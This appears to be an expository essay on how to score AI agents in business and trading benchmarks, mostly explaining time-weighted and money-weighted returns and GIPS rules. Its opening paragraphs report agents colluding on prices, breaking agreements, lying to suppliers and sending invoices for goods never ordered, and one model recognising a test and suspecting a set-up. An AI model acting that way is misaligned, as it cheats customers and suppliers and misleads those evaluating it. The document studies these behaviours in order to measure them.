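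It is hard to tell what these agreements were worth, because the agents kept breaking them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed, summarising a TechCrunch report, counts eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Andon Labs lists Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 as a solo score, so collusion cannot have contributed to it, although Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both link the figure to the competitive test.

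An agent can earn a high balance without lying. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, which came first in the September comparison, never lied. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, about a third as much as Astra. This gap does not prove that honesty raises balances, since the models differ in many other ways. A better test would compare the same model's balances with and without a check that blocks false statements to suppliers.

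Agents may also behave differently in a simulation than in a real business. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was taking Vending-Bench 2, remembered details from the paper and suspected that a supplier's closure was a set-up. An agent that thinks its suppliers are software might lie to them more readily, or it might behave better because it expects someone to check. But the invoices in the Bottleneck Labs test went to real people, so agents misbehave outside simulations too.

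### Disqualify, deduct or report separately

Benchmark designers could disqualify any agent that breaks certain rules. This is simple, and no amount of profit could then make up for fraud. Make Me a Million-Bench banned cold outreach and required easy refunds. The ban on outreach would have covered most of what Qwen and Grok did in the Bottleneck Labs test. But it is hard to decide how serious an offence must be to disqualify an agent. If a single lie were enough, only Astra would remain of the five models whose balances Andon Labs charts together in its September post. An agent that misquoted one soda price would get the same penalty as one that ran a cartel all year. Strict penalties also favour agents whose lies are harder to detect.

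Deducting the harm would keep every agent in the ranking and penalize small offences less than large ones. This works well for refunds, because the amount is usually known, but badly when the victims' loss is hard to estimate or small for each person. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs test sent 2,797 emails. If each one took ten seconds to deal with, at $25 an hour, the harm would come to about $194, which seems too little for a campaign that led one recipient to complain publicly about getting three emails a day. Nobody paid the voided invoices, so the deduction for those would be close to zero. Misconduct can also remain profitable after a deduction. An agent that made $2,000 from a cartel and had $1,500 deducted for it would still be $500 ahead.

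Designers could instead leave the balance unchanged and publish measures of conduct beside it, such as the number of lies per run and the share of valid refund requests that the agent paid. An owner choosing an agent for a real shop could then reject one that cheats customers, while a researcher studying negotiation could still compare all the balances. But many readers will look only at the ranking, where cheating still improves an agent's position. Conduct scores from different tests can also conflict. TechFeed notes that five days before Andon Labs published its findings on Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two companies tested it in different settings, so both results could be correct.

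Refunds an agent owes and payments it took for work it never delivered are debts, so a benchmark should deduct them before it calculates any profit. Disqualification makes sense for a short list of offences that the designers announce in advance and can detect reliably, such as billing people who ordered nothing. Lies in a negotiation are harder to detect and to value in money, so it is better to report them separately, along with the definition of a lie and the number of runs.

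## Returns when someone else adds or removes money

Owners of real accounts usually add or withdraw money during a test. During the 21-day trading contest in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, users deposited 4,984 ether into their agents' accounts and withdrew 4,589. A ranking by final balance would put an agent last if its owner withdrew everything on the final day, however well the agent had traded.

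Investment funds account for outside deposits and withdrawals by using the time-weighted return. To calculate it, a fund values the account just before each deposit or withdrawal, then divides the value at the end of each period between them by the value at its start. This gives a growth factor for each period, such as 1.10 for a gain of 10% or 0.95 for a loss of 5%. The return is the product of these factors minus one.

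### One record, three scores

Suppose an agent starts the year with $1,000 in a trading account and has $1,100 by the end of June. The owner then adds $9,000, which brings the account to $10,100. The account falls 5% in the second half of the year and ends at $9,595.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final value over stake | 9,595 ÷ 1,000 − 1 | +859.5% |
| Money made | 9,595 − 1,000 − 9,000 | −$405 |
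| Time-weighted return | 1.10 × 0.95 − 1 | +4.5% |

The first score is useless because nearly all of the increase came from the owner's deposit. The other two are both correct, even though one shows a loss and the other a gain. The owner lost $405 because most of the money arrived just before the portfolio fell in value. The agent did not choose the deposit date, and a dollar that stayed in the account all year would have grown to $1.045.

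The time-weighted return also corrects the ranking of the four shops from the first section. It gives agents A, B and D +44% each and C −19%, whereas the final balances put C ahead of A and D.

### Why the size of the deposit cancels out

Call the stake V₀, the value just before the flow V₁, the flow F and the final value V₂. Then:

time-weighted return = (V₁ ÷ V₀) × (V₂ ÷ (V₁ + F)) − 1

If the account grows by a factor g after the flow, the final value V₂ is g × (V₁ + F). Dividing V₂ by (V₁ + F) leaves g, so F cancels and the return is (V₁ ÷ V₀) × g − 1. The same happens with a withdrawal, which is a negative F, and with each further flow, which adds another fraction to the formula.

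The next table repeats the example with different flows at the end of June.

| Owner's flow | Final account value | Money made | Time-weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$600 | $475 | $75 | +4.5% |
| $0 | $1,045 | $45 | +4.5% |
| +$900 | $1,900 | $0 | +4.5% |
| +$9,000 | $9,595 | −$405 | +4.5% |

How much money the owner adds or removes determines whether the year ends in profit or loss, but it doesn't change the agent's score as long as g doesn't depend on how much the owner adds.

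The method fails if the account ever falls to zero, because the growth factor for that period is zero and the product of the factors then stays zero whatever the agent earns later. An owner who refills a bankrupt agent's account should therefore start a new record and publish the old one beside it, so that readers can still see the failure.

### Estimating the return without a valuation

Sometimes nobody valued the account on the day the money arrived. The Modified Dietz method estimates the return from the opening value, the closing value, and the dates and sizes of the flows:

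return = (closing value − opening value − total flows) ÷ (opening value + each flow × the share of the period it spent in the account)

In the example, the $9,000 was in the account for half the year. The result is −405 ÷ (1,000 + 0.5 × 9,000), or −405 ÷ 5,500, which is −7.4%. The true time-weighted return is +4.5%, so the estimate is almost 12 percentage points too low and has the wrong sign.

The Modified Dietz estimate fails because it spreads the result over the whole year. An account that gained 10% while small and then lost 5% while large gets about the same score as one that lost 7% at a steady rate. CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020) classifies Modified Dietz as a money-weighted method, and the first account's money-weighted return, explained in the next section, is close to the estimate at −7.3%. The handbook accepts Modified Dietz only as an estimate of a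 time-weighted return.

The date of the flow also affects the Modified Dietz return. With the same 10% gain before the flow and 5% loss after it, the return would be −4.5% if the $9,000 had arrived a tenth of the way through the year, and −21.3% if it had arrived nine tenths of the way through.

For small flows the method works much better:

| Deposit at mid-year | Share of stake | Modified Dietz | Time-weighted return |
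|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5% | +4.1% | +4.5% |
| $100 | 10% | +3.8% | +4.5% |
| $500 | 50% | +1.6% | +4.5% |
| $9,000 | 900% | −7.4% | +4.5% |

In one of the handbook's examples, an account starts June with $100,000, pays out $2,000 on 6 June, receives $20,000 on 11 June and ends the month at $135,000. The Modified Dietz estimate for the month is 15.31%. If the firm also values the account right after the deposit, at $125,000, the returns are 7.06% for the first part of the month and 8.00% for the second, which compound to 15.63%. The two answers are close because the account grew in both parts. CFA Institute warns that the estimate is least accurate when large flows coincide with a volatile market, and an account run by an agent trading cryptocurrency could easily meet both conditions.

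### What the GIPS standards require

The rules are in section 2 of the standards. For accounts that a firm groups into a composite, the main ones are:

- **2.A.23:** the firm must value each account at least monthly, at the month end or on the last business day, and on the date of every large cash flow. It must define "large" for each composite.
- **2.A.24:** unless it calculates daily returns, the firm must calculate a separate return for the stretches before and after each large cash flow. For smaller flows, it must adjust for the number of days the money was in the account. It must then link the returns, which means multiplying the growth factors.
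- **2.A.19 and 2.A.20:** the firm must use fair values and follow its own valuation policy.

If a fund shared by several investors is not in a composite, firms must value it whenever anyone buys in or cashes out (2.A.25). The standards recommend, but do not require, that firms value accounts on the date of every external cash flow (2.B.1). They required only quarterly valuation before 2001, and have required valuation at large cash flows since 2010.

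CFA Institute defines a large cash flow as one large enough that it may distort the return if the firm does not value the account. The firm sets this threshold as an amount of money or a percentage of assets. It must also decide whether the threshold applies to single flows or to the total over a stated period.

It has to do this in advance because the choice of method can greatly change the result. Suppose a second agent also starts with $1,000 but has the two halves of the year in the opposite order. It loses 5%, receives $9,000, and then gains 10%. It ends with $10,945, so its owner made $945. Its time-weighted return is +4.5%, the same as the first agent's, but Modified Dietz gives +17.2%. A firm that could choose after seeing the results would value the first account when the deposit arrived and report +4.5%, then skip that valuation for the second and report +17.2%.

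The handbook calls this valuing "opportunistically" and forbids it. In its example, a firm sets the level at 5% of the account's value at the start of the month. The firm must then value the account for every flow of 5% or more, and must not value it for any smaller flow. A firm also may not set a high level just to avoid valuing the account, or base the level on how much a flow changes the return.

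Anyone scoring agents could adopt the same rule. For a trading account, it is easier to have software value the account at every deposit, so that nobody has to decide what "large" means. This is possible because prices are available all day.

### Hourly and daily returns in agent tests

Some tests of trading agents already compound many short-period returns. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models paper accounts of $10,000 each and let them trade six cryptocurrencies and seventeen US shares from 13 April to 13 May 2026. The agents made decisions every four hours, and nobody reset their accounts. The platform recorded each account's value at fixed intervals, and the headline return is the product of the hourly growth factors, minus one.

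With no deposits or withdrawals, this equals the ordinary return. If an account goes from $10,000 to $9,900 and then to $10,395, the growth factors are 0.99 and 1.05, and their product is 1.0395. That is simply 10,395 ÷ 10,000. In general:

(V₁ ÷ V₀) × (V₂ ÷ V₁) × … × (V_T ÷ V_T₋₁) = V_T ÷ V₀

If no one adds or removes money, the total return depends only on the first and last account values. Each period's growth is its ending value divided by its starting value, so the values in between cancel when the periods are multiplied together. The total is therefore the same with 15-minute, hourly or daily returns. *OpenPM* (2026), a test of agents that manage share portfolios, divides the final value by the starting value directly. It keeps dividends in the account as cash, which is consistent with GIPS because GIPS does not count dividends or interest as external cash flows.

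Multiplying short returns does not remove a deposit, however. The formula used by Zhao and colleagues has no term for external flows, and their accounts did not need one. Applied to the $1,000 example, it would count the jump from $1,100 to $10,100 as a gain of 818% in an hour, and the return for the year would again be +859.5%. Valuing the account just before the money arrives and starting the next stretch from the new total removes the deposit.

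Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, include that step in a year-long record of a real account holding Chinese shares. AI agents did most of the programming on the trading system, but people approved the changes and carried out the trades, so this is not a record of an agent acting alone. The daily return is:

daily return = (today's close − yesterday's close − external flow) ÷ (yesterday's close + external flow)

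Over 241 trading days the linked return was +11.1%, against −6.1% for the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. The paper splits the year into three parts, with returns of +13.2%, −14.8% and +15.2%. Multiplying their growth factors gives the same +11.1%, while adding the percentages would give +13.6%.

The formula assumes that money arrives at the start of the day. If the $1,000 account had made its whole 10% gain in one day and the owner had added the $9,000 that evening, the formula would divide a $100 profit by $10,000 and report 1% for the day. An end-of-day assumption would give the correct 10%, but it would be wrong for money that arrived in the morning. GIPS allows either assumption as long as the firm applies it consistently. For an agent that trades around the clock, recording the time of each deposit and valuing the account at that moment is safer.

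Liu and Chen's software treats a missing cash-flow entry as zero, so an unrecorded deposit would look like profit. They also annualise the 15.2% gain from the last 65 trading days to 73.3%. GIPS forbids annualising returns for periods of less than a year (2.A.12), and most tests of agents are far shorter than that.

Published returns are hard to use when it is unclear how they were calculated. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports a median "true return" of 0.492× for its 21-day contest but does not explain how it treated deposits and withdrawals. Suppose an owner deposits one ether, the agent loses half of it, the owner adds another ether, and the balance then stays at 1.5. The "true return" could be either 0.5, the time-weighted growth factor, or 0.75, the fraction of the deposits the owner still has.

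The difference matters here because owners withdrew 92% of the ether they deposited. If 0.492× is the amount returned per ether deposited, the larger accounts must have done much better than the typical one. If it is a time-weighted figure, many owners may also have withdrawn before the worst losses.

A time-weighted return removes only the effect of external flows. It still reflects market movements and luck, as the results of Zhao and colleagues show. Zhao and colleagues also scored how well the models used their tools, partly by having another language model read records of their decisions. During the month, pairs of models swapped places 21 times in the ranking by return, but the ranking by tool use never changed. Grok 4.20 had the highest return and the lowest tool score. The steadier ranking may be a better measure of how the models work, but one month is too short to show whether it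 predicts profit.

### Valuing a half-sold shop

An account is easy to value at the moment of a deposit if it holds listed shares, but a shop with unsold goods is harder. Suppose an agent starts a web shop with $1,000. Halfway through the year it has $400 in cash and unsold goods that cost $600, and the owner adds $2,000. By the end of the year the agent has sold everything and has $3,300, so the owner has made $300.

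The time-weighted return depends on what the unsold goods were worth on the day of the deposit:

| Value of the goods | Account value | First half | Second half | Time-weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (quick sale at 10% of cost) | $460 | −54.0% | +34.1% | −38.3% |
| $600 (wholesale price) | $1,000 | 0.0% | +10.0% | +10.0% |
| $1,200 (expected retail price) | $1,600 | +60.0% | −8.3% | +46.7% |

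All three rows describe the same shop and the same $300. Without the deposit, the halfway value would cancel, as the hourly values do, so the choice of price would not matter. The larger the deposit relative to the account, the less an error in the halfway value cancels. Here, overvaluing the account by 3% would raise the overall growth factor by about 2%.

Under the GIPS definition, fair value is the price that a willing buyer and an unrelated, willing seller would agree on in an orderly sale. For a shop's stock, that is what another business would pay for the whole lot, which may be close to the wholesale price if the goods are popular and much lower if they are not. It is not the quick-sale price, because a forced sale is not orderly, or the full retail price, which the shop gets only after finding a customer for each item.

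The standards also recommend an order of sources for valuing investments (2.B.6), starting with quoted prices for the identical investment in an active market and ending with the firm's own assumptions. An unlaunched product falls in the last category. If an agent has spent $700 of its $1,000 on building an app when the owner adds money, the account may be worth $1,000 or $300, and nobody can check. Valuing the app at zero records a 70% loss in the first half of the year and counts all the value from the launch as a gain in the second half.

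Even a market price can be a misleading measure of what a holding is worth. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports a contest in which agents traded twelve memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value rests mostly on popularity. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 agents bought the same coin within an hour. The last traded price in such a market is what one small buyer paid, so an owner can't use it to work out what 1,544 agents would get if they all sold.

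CFA Institute warns in its handbook that bad prices may cause larger errors than an approximation would. Firms must value private investments, such as unlisted companies and property, at least quarterly, but they do not have to revalue them when large cash flows occur and may use the Modified Dietz approximation instead.

A web shop is more like an unlisted company than a portfolio of shares, so this exception seems the better rule for it. For the shop above, Modified Dietz gives 300 ÷ (1,000 + 0.5 × 2,000), or +15%, without anyone having to price the goods. The estimate is rough because the deposit was twice the size of the account, but it doesn't range from −38% to +47% depending on who values the goods. An owner who can choose when to deposit could also wait until the shop has sold most of its stock and its value is mostly cash.

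### When extra money is harder to use

The proof that the deposit cancels out relies on the account growing at the same rate however much the owner adds. This doesn't hold for a vending machine. In the first section's example, agent B's extra $1,000 sits unused in the bank, so B's growth factor for the second half is 2,440 ÷ 2,200, or 1.109. B's time-weighted return is +33%, against +44% for agent A.

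Fund managers have a milder version of this problem, because they need time to invest a large deposit. GIPS lets a firm define a significant cash flow, which is a client's deposit or withdrawal big enough to keep the firm from following its strategy for a while. The firm can hold such a deposit in a temporary new account until it has invested the money, or leave the client's account out of the composite for a time. In one of CFA Institute's sample reports, the firm removes an account for the month if a flow exceeds 25% of the account's value. The firm must define "significant" as an amount or a percentage, so it cannot wait to see whether a deposit hurt its results before deciding if it counts.

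For an agent, a temporary account would need a fixed end date. B might have left the $1,000 unused because there was nothing worth buying, or because it never thought of asking for a second machine. After a month or two, leaving the money idle is one of the agent's decisions and should count in its return. If the owner deposits money to buy a second machine, it is simpler to give that machine its own account and record.

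The time-weighted return also gives equal weight to results on different amounts of money. In the $1,000 example, the 10% gain was worth $100 and the 5% loss was worth $505, yet each counts as one growth factor. That is fair to the agent if trading $10,000 is no harder than trading $1,000. But the agent may have made its 10% on a few bargains in which it could invest only a few hundred dollars, so someone about to give it $10,000 should give more weight to the second half of the year.

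The simplest remedy is to publish the size of the account beside each return. The sample GIPS reports do this for every year, so a reader can see whether a firm earned its best returns while it was small. In the example, the entry would be +10% on $1,000 and −5% on $10,100. If the owner also changed the model or the task when adding the money, the two returns should stay separate, because their compounded return would not describe either version of the agent.

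## Returns when the agent decides when to raise or spend money

A time-weighted return ignores the size and timing of deposits and withdrawals, which is fair when the owner chose them. But some agents make these choices themselves. An agent that runs a company may decide when to sell shares or take out a loan, and one that runs a shop may decide when to send money back to its owner. If an agent asks for $9,000 just before its investments fall, the mistake should lower its score.

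### One rate for all the money

The money-weighted return is the constant rate of growth that would turn all the money paid in, on the dates it arrived, into the final account value. Investors also call it the internal rate of return. Suppose an account starts with V₀ and receives flows F₁, F₂ and so on at the end of each period. The growth factor per period, x, is the solution to:

final value = V₀xⁿ + F₁xⁿ⁻¹ + F₂xⁿ⁻² + …

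Here n is the number of periods, and a withdrawal is a negative F.

The account in the last section started with $1,000, received $9,000 halfway through the year and ended with $9,595. With half-years as the periods, the $1,000 grows for two periods and the $9,000 for one:

1,000x² + 9,000x = 9,595

x = (−9,000 + √(9,000² + 4 × 1,000 × 9,595)) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.963

The money shrank by 3.7% per half-year, or 7.3% over the year. At that rate the $1,000 becomes about $927 and the $9,000 becomes about $8,668, which add up to $9,595.

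The −7.3% return measures how the owner's money did, including the effect of when it arrived, while the time-weighted return of +4.5% measures how the agent did with whatever money it had. If the owner picked the date, scoring the agent at −7.3% penalizes it for the owner's timing. But if the agent asked for the $9,000 because it expected prices to rise, that was a bad decision, and the +4.5% leaves it out.

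The other account in that section, which lost 5% before the deposit and gained 10% after it, has the same time-weighted return but a money-weighted return of +17.8%.

A money-weighted return needs no valuation on the day the money arrives. The half-sold shop, whose time-weighted return ranged from −38% to +47%, has a single money-weighted return of +15.3%, because the calculation uses only the deposits and the final $3,300.

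The evaluator still has to decide which payments are external cash flows. CFA Institute's *Q & A Database* explains that for an investment portfolio, expense payments count as external flows, while income and transaction costs do not. This would be a bad rule for a shop, because if advertising counted as an external flow, an agent could waste $500 on it without lowering its return. For a business, only payments to or from its owners should count as external flows.

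### When the GIPS standards allow it

The GIPS standards require time-weighted returns by default. Under provision 1.A.35, CFA Institute lets a firm present money-weighted returns instead only if the firm controls the external cash flows and the portfolio has at least one of these features:

- **Closed-end:** investors cannot join or leave whenever they like.
- **Fixed life:** the fund closes after a set time.
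- **Fixed commitment:** investors promise an amount in advance, and the manager calls for it when needed.
- **Illiquid investments:** a significant part of the strategy is to hold things that are hard to sell quickly, such as buildings or unlisted companies.

CFA Institute explains in its handbook that clients usually decide when money moves in or out, and managers should not gain or lose from decisions they don't control. But in many private funds, the manager decides when to call for money as part of the investment decision, so performance should reflect that timing. A firm that fails the test may show a money-weighted return only as extra information beside the time-weighted one.

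Firms also have to keep using the type of return they chose (1.A.36), so that they can't switch to whichever looks better. They may change it for a good reason, such as a new law or a change in the fund's structure.

### Should control decide the choice for agents?

Applying the rule to AI agents needs an argument, which has three premises:

1. A score for decision quality should reflect the agent's own decisions and leave out other people's.
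2. When an agent sets the date and size of a cash flow, that is one of its decisions.
3. A money-weighted return reflects the timing of cash flows, and a time-weighted return does not.

If all three are true, evaluators should use a time-weighted return when the owner controls the cash flows and a money-weighted return when the agent does.

Scoring agents on their own decisions seems hard to object to, since the money made already covers what the owner earned.

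A money-weighted return suits flows the agent controls and a time-weighted return suits flows the owner controls, but many accounts have both. Suppose an agent raises money in March and the owner withdraws some in June to pay the rent. A money-weighted return for the year would let the timing of the owner's withdrawal affect the agent's score, while a time-weighted return would leave out the effect of the agent's decision to raise money. The evaluator could value the account at the June withdrawal, calculate separate money-weighted returns for the periods before and after it, and multiply the two growth factors. This would remove the effect of the owner's timing and keep the effect of the agent's.

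The weakest premise is that the agent decides, because an agent can rarely take money without someone else's agreement. This may be why GIPS requires more than control. A client who can withdraw money on any day has a say over the flows, regardless of the contract's terms, while a client who has committed a fixed amount does not. This reason would explain three of the four features, though CFA Institute does not give it.

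### An owner who sometimes says no

Suppose an agent starts the year with $1,000, and its investments return 0% in the first quarter, 20% in the second, -10% in the third and 0% in the fourth. At the end of March, the agent asks its owner for another $1,000. The table compares the results if the owner agrees immediately with the results if the owner refuses but agrees when the agent asks again at the end of June.

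| | Owner agrees in March | Owner refuses in March, agrees in June |
|---|---|---|
| Final account value | $2,160 | $1,980 |
| Money made | $160 | −$20 |
| Time-weighted return | +8.0% | +8.0% |
| Money-weighted return | +9.2% | −1.3% |

The agent's March request was good, since the extra $1,000 would have earned $80. Its June request was bad and lost $100. The −1.3% return reflects only the June request, because the March request led to no payment. If an owner instead refuses every bad request, the agent's money-weighted return will make its judgement look better than it is.

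A calculation of what would have happened if the owner had agreed to every request would be partly guesswork, because an agent that had received $1,000 in March might not have asked again in June.

The owner would do better to commit an amount before the test starts, say $2,000, and let the agent draw on it at any time. The agent would then control when it receives money, so a money-weighted return would be fair. An owner who wants to keep a veto should use the time-weighted return as the main score and publish a list of the agent's requests, with the date, amount and answer for each.

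### EnterpriseArena

Some benchmarks already let agents raise money. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian et al., 2026) introduced EnterpriseArena, in which an agent is the chief financial officer of a simulated lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. The economy follows real data from 2015 to 2025 with the dates hidden.

Each month the agent can make up to 20 tool calls to check its cash, records and the market. It then either closes the books to get accurate accounts, asks for money, or does nothing. It can ask for money by offering new shares or applying for a loan. Investors may refuse, and each successful share sale cuts the chance of the next one by a quarter. Lenders become less willing once the company's debt passes half of its equity, and they always refuse when debt reaches about 1.17 times equity. If a request succeeds, the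 company gets 70% to 100% of the amount after one to six months.

The run ends with a score of zero if the company's cash falls below zero. Otherwise:

score = 5 × revenue over the last twelve months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

Han and colleagues tested eleven models and, for comparison, two finance professionals. The table shows the professionals and five of the models. All amounts are averages in millions of dollars.

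| | Score | Runs that survived | Money raised | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 152.2 | 100% | 207.1 | 136.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.8 | 80% | 92.4 | 65.3 |
| GLM-5 | 29.2 | 20% | 73.0 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.1 | 50% | 61.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0 | 20% | 31.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 1.7 | −2.6 |

Five of the eleven models went bankrupt in every run. The paper reports an overall survival rate of 16%, but the rates it lists for the eleven models average 19%. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two smallest models, did far better than the 397-billion-parameter version, which scored 16.0.

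### Money raised and money earned

Han and colleagues report the money raised separately, but their score counts it the same as money earned. A company that sells $10 million of new shares just before month 132 scores $10 million more. A $10 million loan has the same effect, even though the company has to pay it back.

Cash made up about 90% of the professionals' score, and the remaining $15.5 million corresponds to revenue of only about $3.1 million a year. They had raised $131.1 million for the company by selling shares and $76.0 million through loans, which together exceed its final score.

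It is unclear whether the shareholders gained anything. The company started with 10.5 million shares at $10 each, or $105 million. Adding the new equity brings that to about $236 million, while the score was $152.2 million before subtracting any loans still outstanding. The comparison is rough because the share price and the score are different ways of valuing the company, but it means the professionals' high score is not evidence that they made money for the shareholders.

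In a run that Han and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4's company ran out of money after the agent repeatedly refused to raise more. It refused in order to avoid debt and dilution (the fall in existing owners' share when a company sells new shares), which don't affect the score. It also stopped checking its balance. Two months before the money ran out, its estimate of the balance was $10.66 million, when the company had $6.3 million.

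Deducting outstanding loans would fix part of the problem. GIPS similarly requires funds to report their assets net of money the manager chose to borrow (2.A.2). New equity could then count as an external cash flow in a money-weighted return. Shares sold in month 131 would add almost nothing to that return, because the money would have no time to grow. Investors can refuse the agent's requests, as the owner did above, but here the refusals are random draws under fixed rules. Their effects should even out over enough runs, unlike the effects of a human owner's judgement.

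Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, ran EnterpriseArena again with 50 runs for each set-up. They wanted to know whether agents do better with a procedural graph, a map of which step should follow which. Their score is an average over the months before a run ends, so it is not comparable with the one above. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Set-up | Average score | Money raised | Runs that survived |
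|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $78.9m | $152.1m | 44% |
| Examples from past runs | $76.8m | $157.5m | 50% |
| Procedural graph | $70.4m | $130.4m | 58% |
| Summaries of past runs | $56.6m | $97.0m | 56% |

The two set-ups that raised the most money had the highest scores and the lowest survival rates. The difference between 44% and 58% survival is only seven runs out of 50, so it could be chance, but the set-up whose company went bankrupt most often still had the highest score.

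Raising money can also be a good decision. Lu and colleagues found that agents survived longer when they asked for money well before a crisis. Without help, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised nothing, and none of its 50 runs reached the second crisis in month 59. A score should therefore reward raising money in time, but by measuring the survival and growth that follow, not the amount raised.

### Two faults of the money-weighted return

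Some accounts have more than one money-weighted return. Suppose an owner gives an agent $1,000 to open a shop. After a year the agent sends back $2,300. A year later the shop needs $1,320 to pay for refunds and closes with nothing left. The equation is:

1,000x² − 2,300x + 1,320 = 0

Both x = 1.1 and x = 1.2 solve it, so the return is either 10% or 20% a year, even though the owner lost $20. There can be more than one positive solution only if the payments change direction more than once. If the owner only pays money in and the account ends with a positive value, there is exactly one positive solution, as in the $1,000 example.

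Early results can also dominate the return. Suppose an agent runs two projects for its owner over ten years, each starting with $1,000. The good project doubles its money in a year, and the bad one loses half over five years. The agent sends the money back to the owner when each project ends.

| Order | Money made | Money-weighted return |
|---|---|---|
| Good project in year 1, bad project in years 6 to 10 | $500 | 93% a year |
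| Bad project in years 1 to 5, good project in year 10 | $500 | 4.7% a year |

An agent that starts with a lucky year can keep a high money-weighted return for a long time, because later losses barely change it. GIPS requires firms to calculate this return from the start of the record (2.A.29), so they cannot drop a bad first year, but a good one stays in too. According to *2020 GIPS® Standards Expand Ability to Use Money-Weighted Returns*, the 2010 edition required a return up to the end of every year, while the current one requires only the latest. Anyone scoring agents should publish the return up to the end of every year, so that readers can see whether most of it came from the first year. Borrowing can also raise the return by delaying when the owner has to put money in.

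### The public market equivalent

The public market equivalent compares an account with an index that received the same money on the same dates. Kaplan and Schoar (2005), in *Private Equity Performance*, used it for private equity funds, which mostly buy whole companies and sell them years later. The formula is:

public market equivalent = sum of (money paid out ÷ index growth) ÷ sum of (money paid in ÷ index growth)

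Index growth is the index's growth factor from the start to the date of each payment. The final account value counts as money paid out. A result above 1 means the owner did better than they would have in the index.

Suppose that an index rose 8% in the first half of the year and fell 10% in the second. Its growth factor was 1.08 by the end of June and 0.972 by the end of the year. For the account that started with $1,000:

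(9,595 ÷ 0.972) ÷ (1,000 + 9,000 ÷ 1.08) ≈ 1.06

The owner lost $405 but still ended with about 6% more than the $9,072 the same deposits would have been worth in the index. Neither the time-weighted nor the money-weighted return shows this advantage, because neither includes a benchmark.

The measure also gives a single value for the shop with two returns: 0.997 if the index grew 5% a year, a small loss compared with the index. For the two projects, it gives 1.24 when the good one comes first and 0.98 when it comes last. The order still matters because money that comes back early can earn more in the index, but the effect is much smaller than the gap between 93% and 4.7%.

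Kaplan and Schoar found that the average fund's return after fees was about equal to that of the S&P 500. Their measure makes no separate adjustment for risk, but Sorensen and Jagannathan (2013), in *The Public Market Equivalent and Private Equity Performance*, show that it is valid however risky the fund is, under two conditions. The investor must have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, and their total wealth must earn the market return. An owner with most of their savings in an index fund and $1,000 with an agent may come close to meeting the wealth condition, but someone who has given an agent most of their savings does not.

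If the comparator is doing nothing, the index growth is always 1, so the measure is the money paid out divided by the money paid in.

### Value added in dollars

The returns so far are all percentages, which can make a large account look worse than a small one even when the large account earned far more money. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Active Managers Are Skilled* gives the example of Peter Lynch, who managed Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, his gross alpha (the return before fees that market exposure doesn't explain) was 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five years, it was 0.2% a month on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. In dollars, his alpha rose from about $0.8 million a month to as much as $20 million.

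Berk and van Binsbergen, in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, therefore measure skill by the value a fund extracts from markets:

value added = account value at the start of the period × (return before fees − comparator's return)

"Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry" found that the average mutual fund added about $3.2 million in value a year, and that large differences between funds lasted for up to ten years.

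With the same index as above, the $1,000 account added $1,000 × (10% − 8%) = $20 in the first half of the year and $10,100 × (−5% + 10%) = $505 in the second, or $525 in total. Most of this came from the second half, when the agent had more money to manage, although it lost money.

But value added also depends on how much money the agent has. Agents A and B from the first section are equally skilled, but they added $440 and $640 compared with doing nothing, because B's owner topped up its account. For mutual funds, Berk and van Binsbergen answer that investors recognise skill and give better funds more money, so a fund's size is partly a result of its skill. That could also apply to an agent that raises its own money from many investors, but not to one whose owner happened to have another $1,000.

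### Crypto agents and the people who bought their tokens

An agent can do well while the people who paid for it lose money. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) studied 11 crypto projects that present themselves as AI investment agents. Each invests money from its treasury and has a token that anyone can buy and sell. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries were $34.3 million ahead, mostly on paper, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens had lost $191.7 million in total.

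This seems to be only partly the difference between a time-weighted and a money-weighted return. Timing did matter for investors who arrived just before the fall, since the tokens fell 93% on average from their peaks. But token holders do not own a fixed share of the treasury as a fund's investors do, so a token's price can be far from the value of the investments behind it. Tokens in one project, Axelrod, were worth $22.7 million at their peak, while its treasury never held more than $2,244.

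Suppose a treasury has $1 million and a million tokens that sell for $100 each. The agent doubles the treasury to $2 million, but the token falls to $7. Someone who bought at $100 has lost $93, even though the agent's return was 100%. The agent never managed most of the buyer's money, which went to whoever sold the token. A return calculated from the treasury's cash flows would not include that loss.

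Yu and colleagues conclude that treasury gains do not reliably reach token holders. At Aiccelerate DAO, the treasury gained while holders lost heavily. At Truth Terminal, the treasury lost money but holders were $24.1 million ahead.

The data has other limits as a test of agents. The researchers could not check whether software or a person made the trades. They used daily balances, so a gift of tokens looks like a purchase at that day's price. Some treasuries also held their own project's token or other small tokens that would be hard to sell at the listed price, so the $34.3 million may be too high.

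A treasury's time-weighted return can still show how well its investments did, because token buyers, not the agent, chose when to buy. The project does, however, choose when to launch a token and how much to raise. A prospective buyer needs to know what earlier buyers earned and whether tokens can be exchanged for a share of the treasury.

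## Records that span a change of task, rules or model

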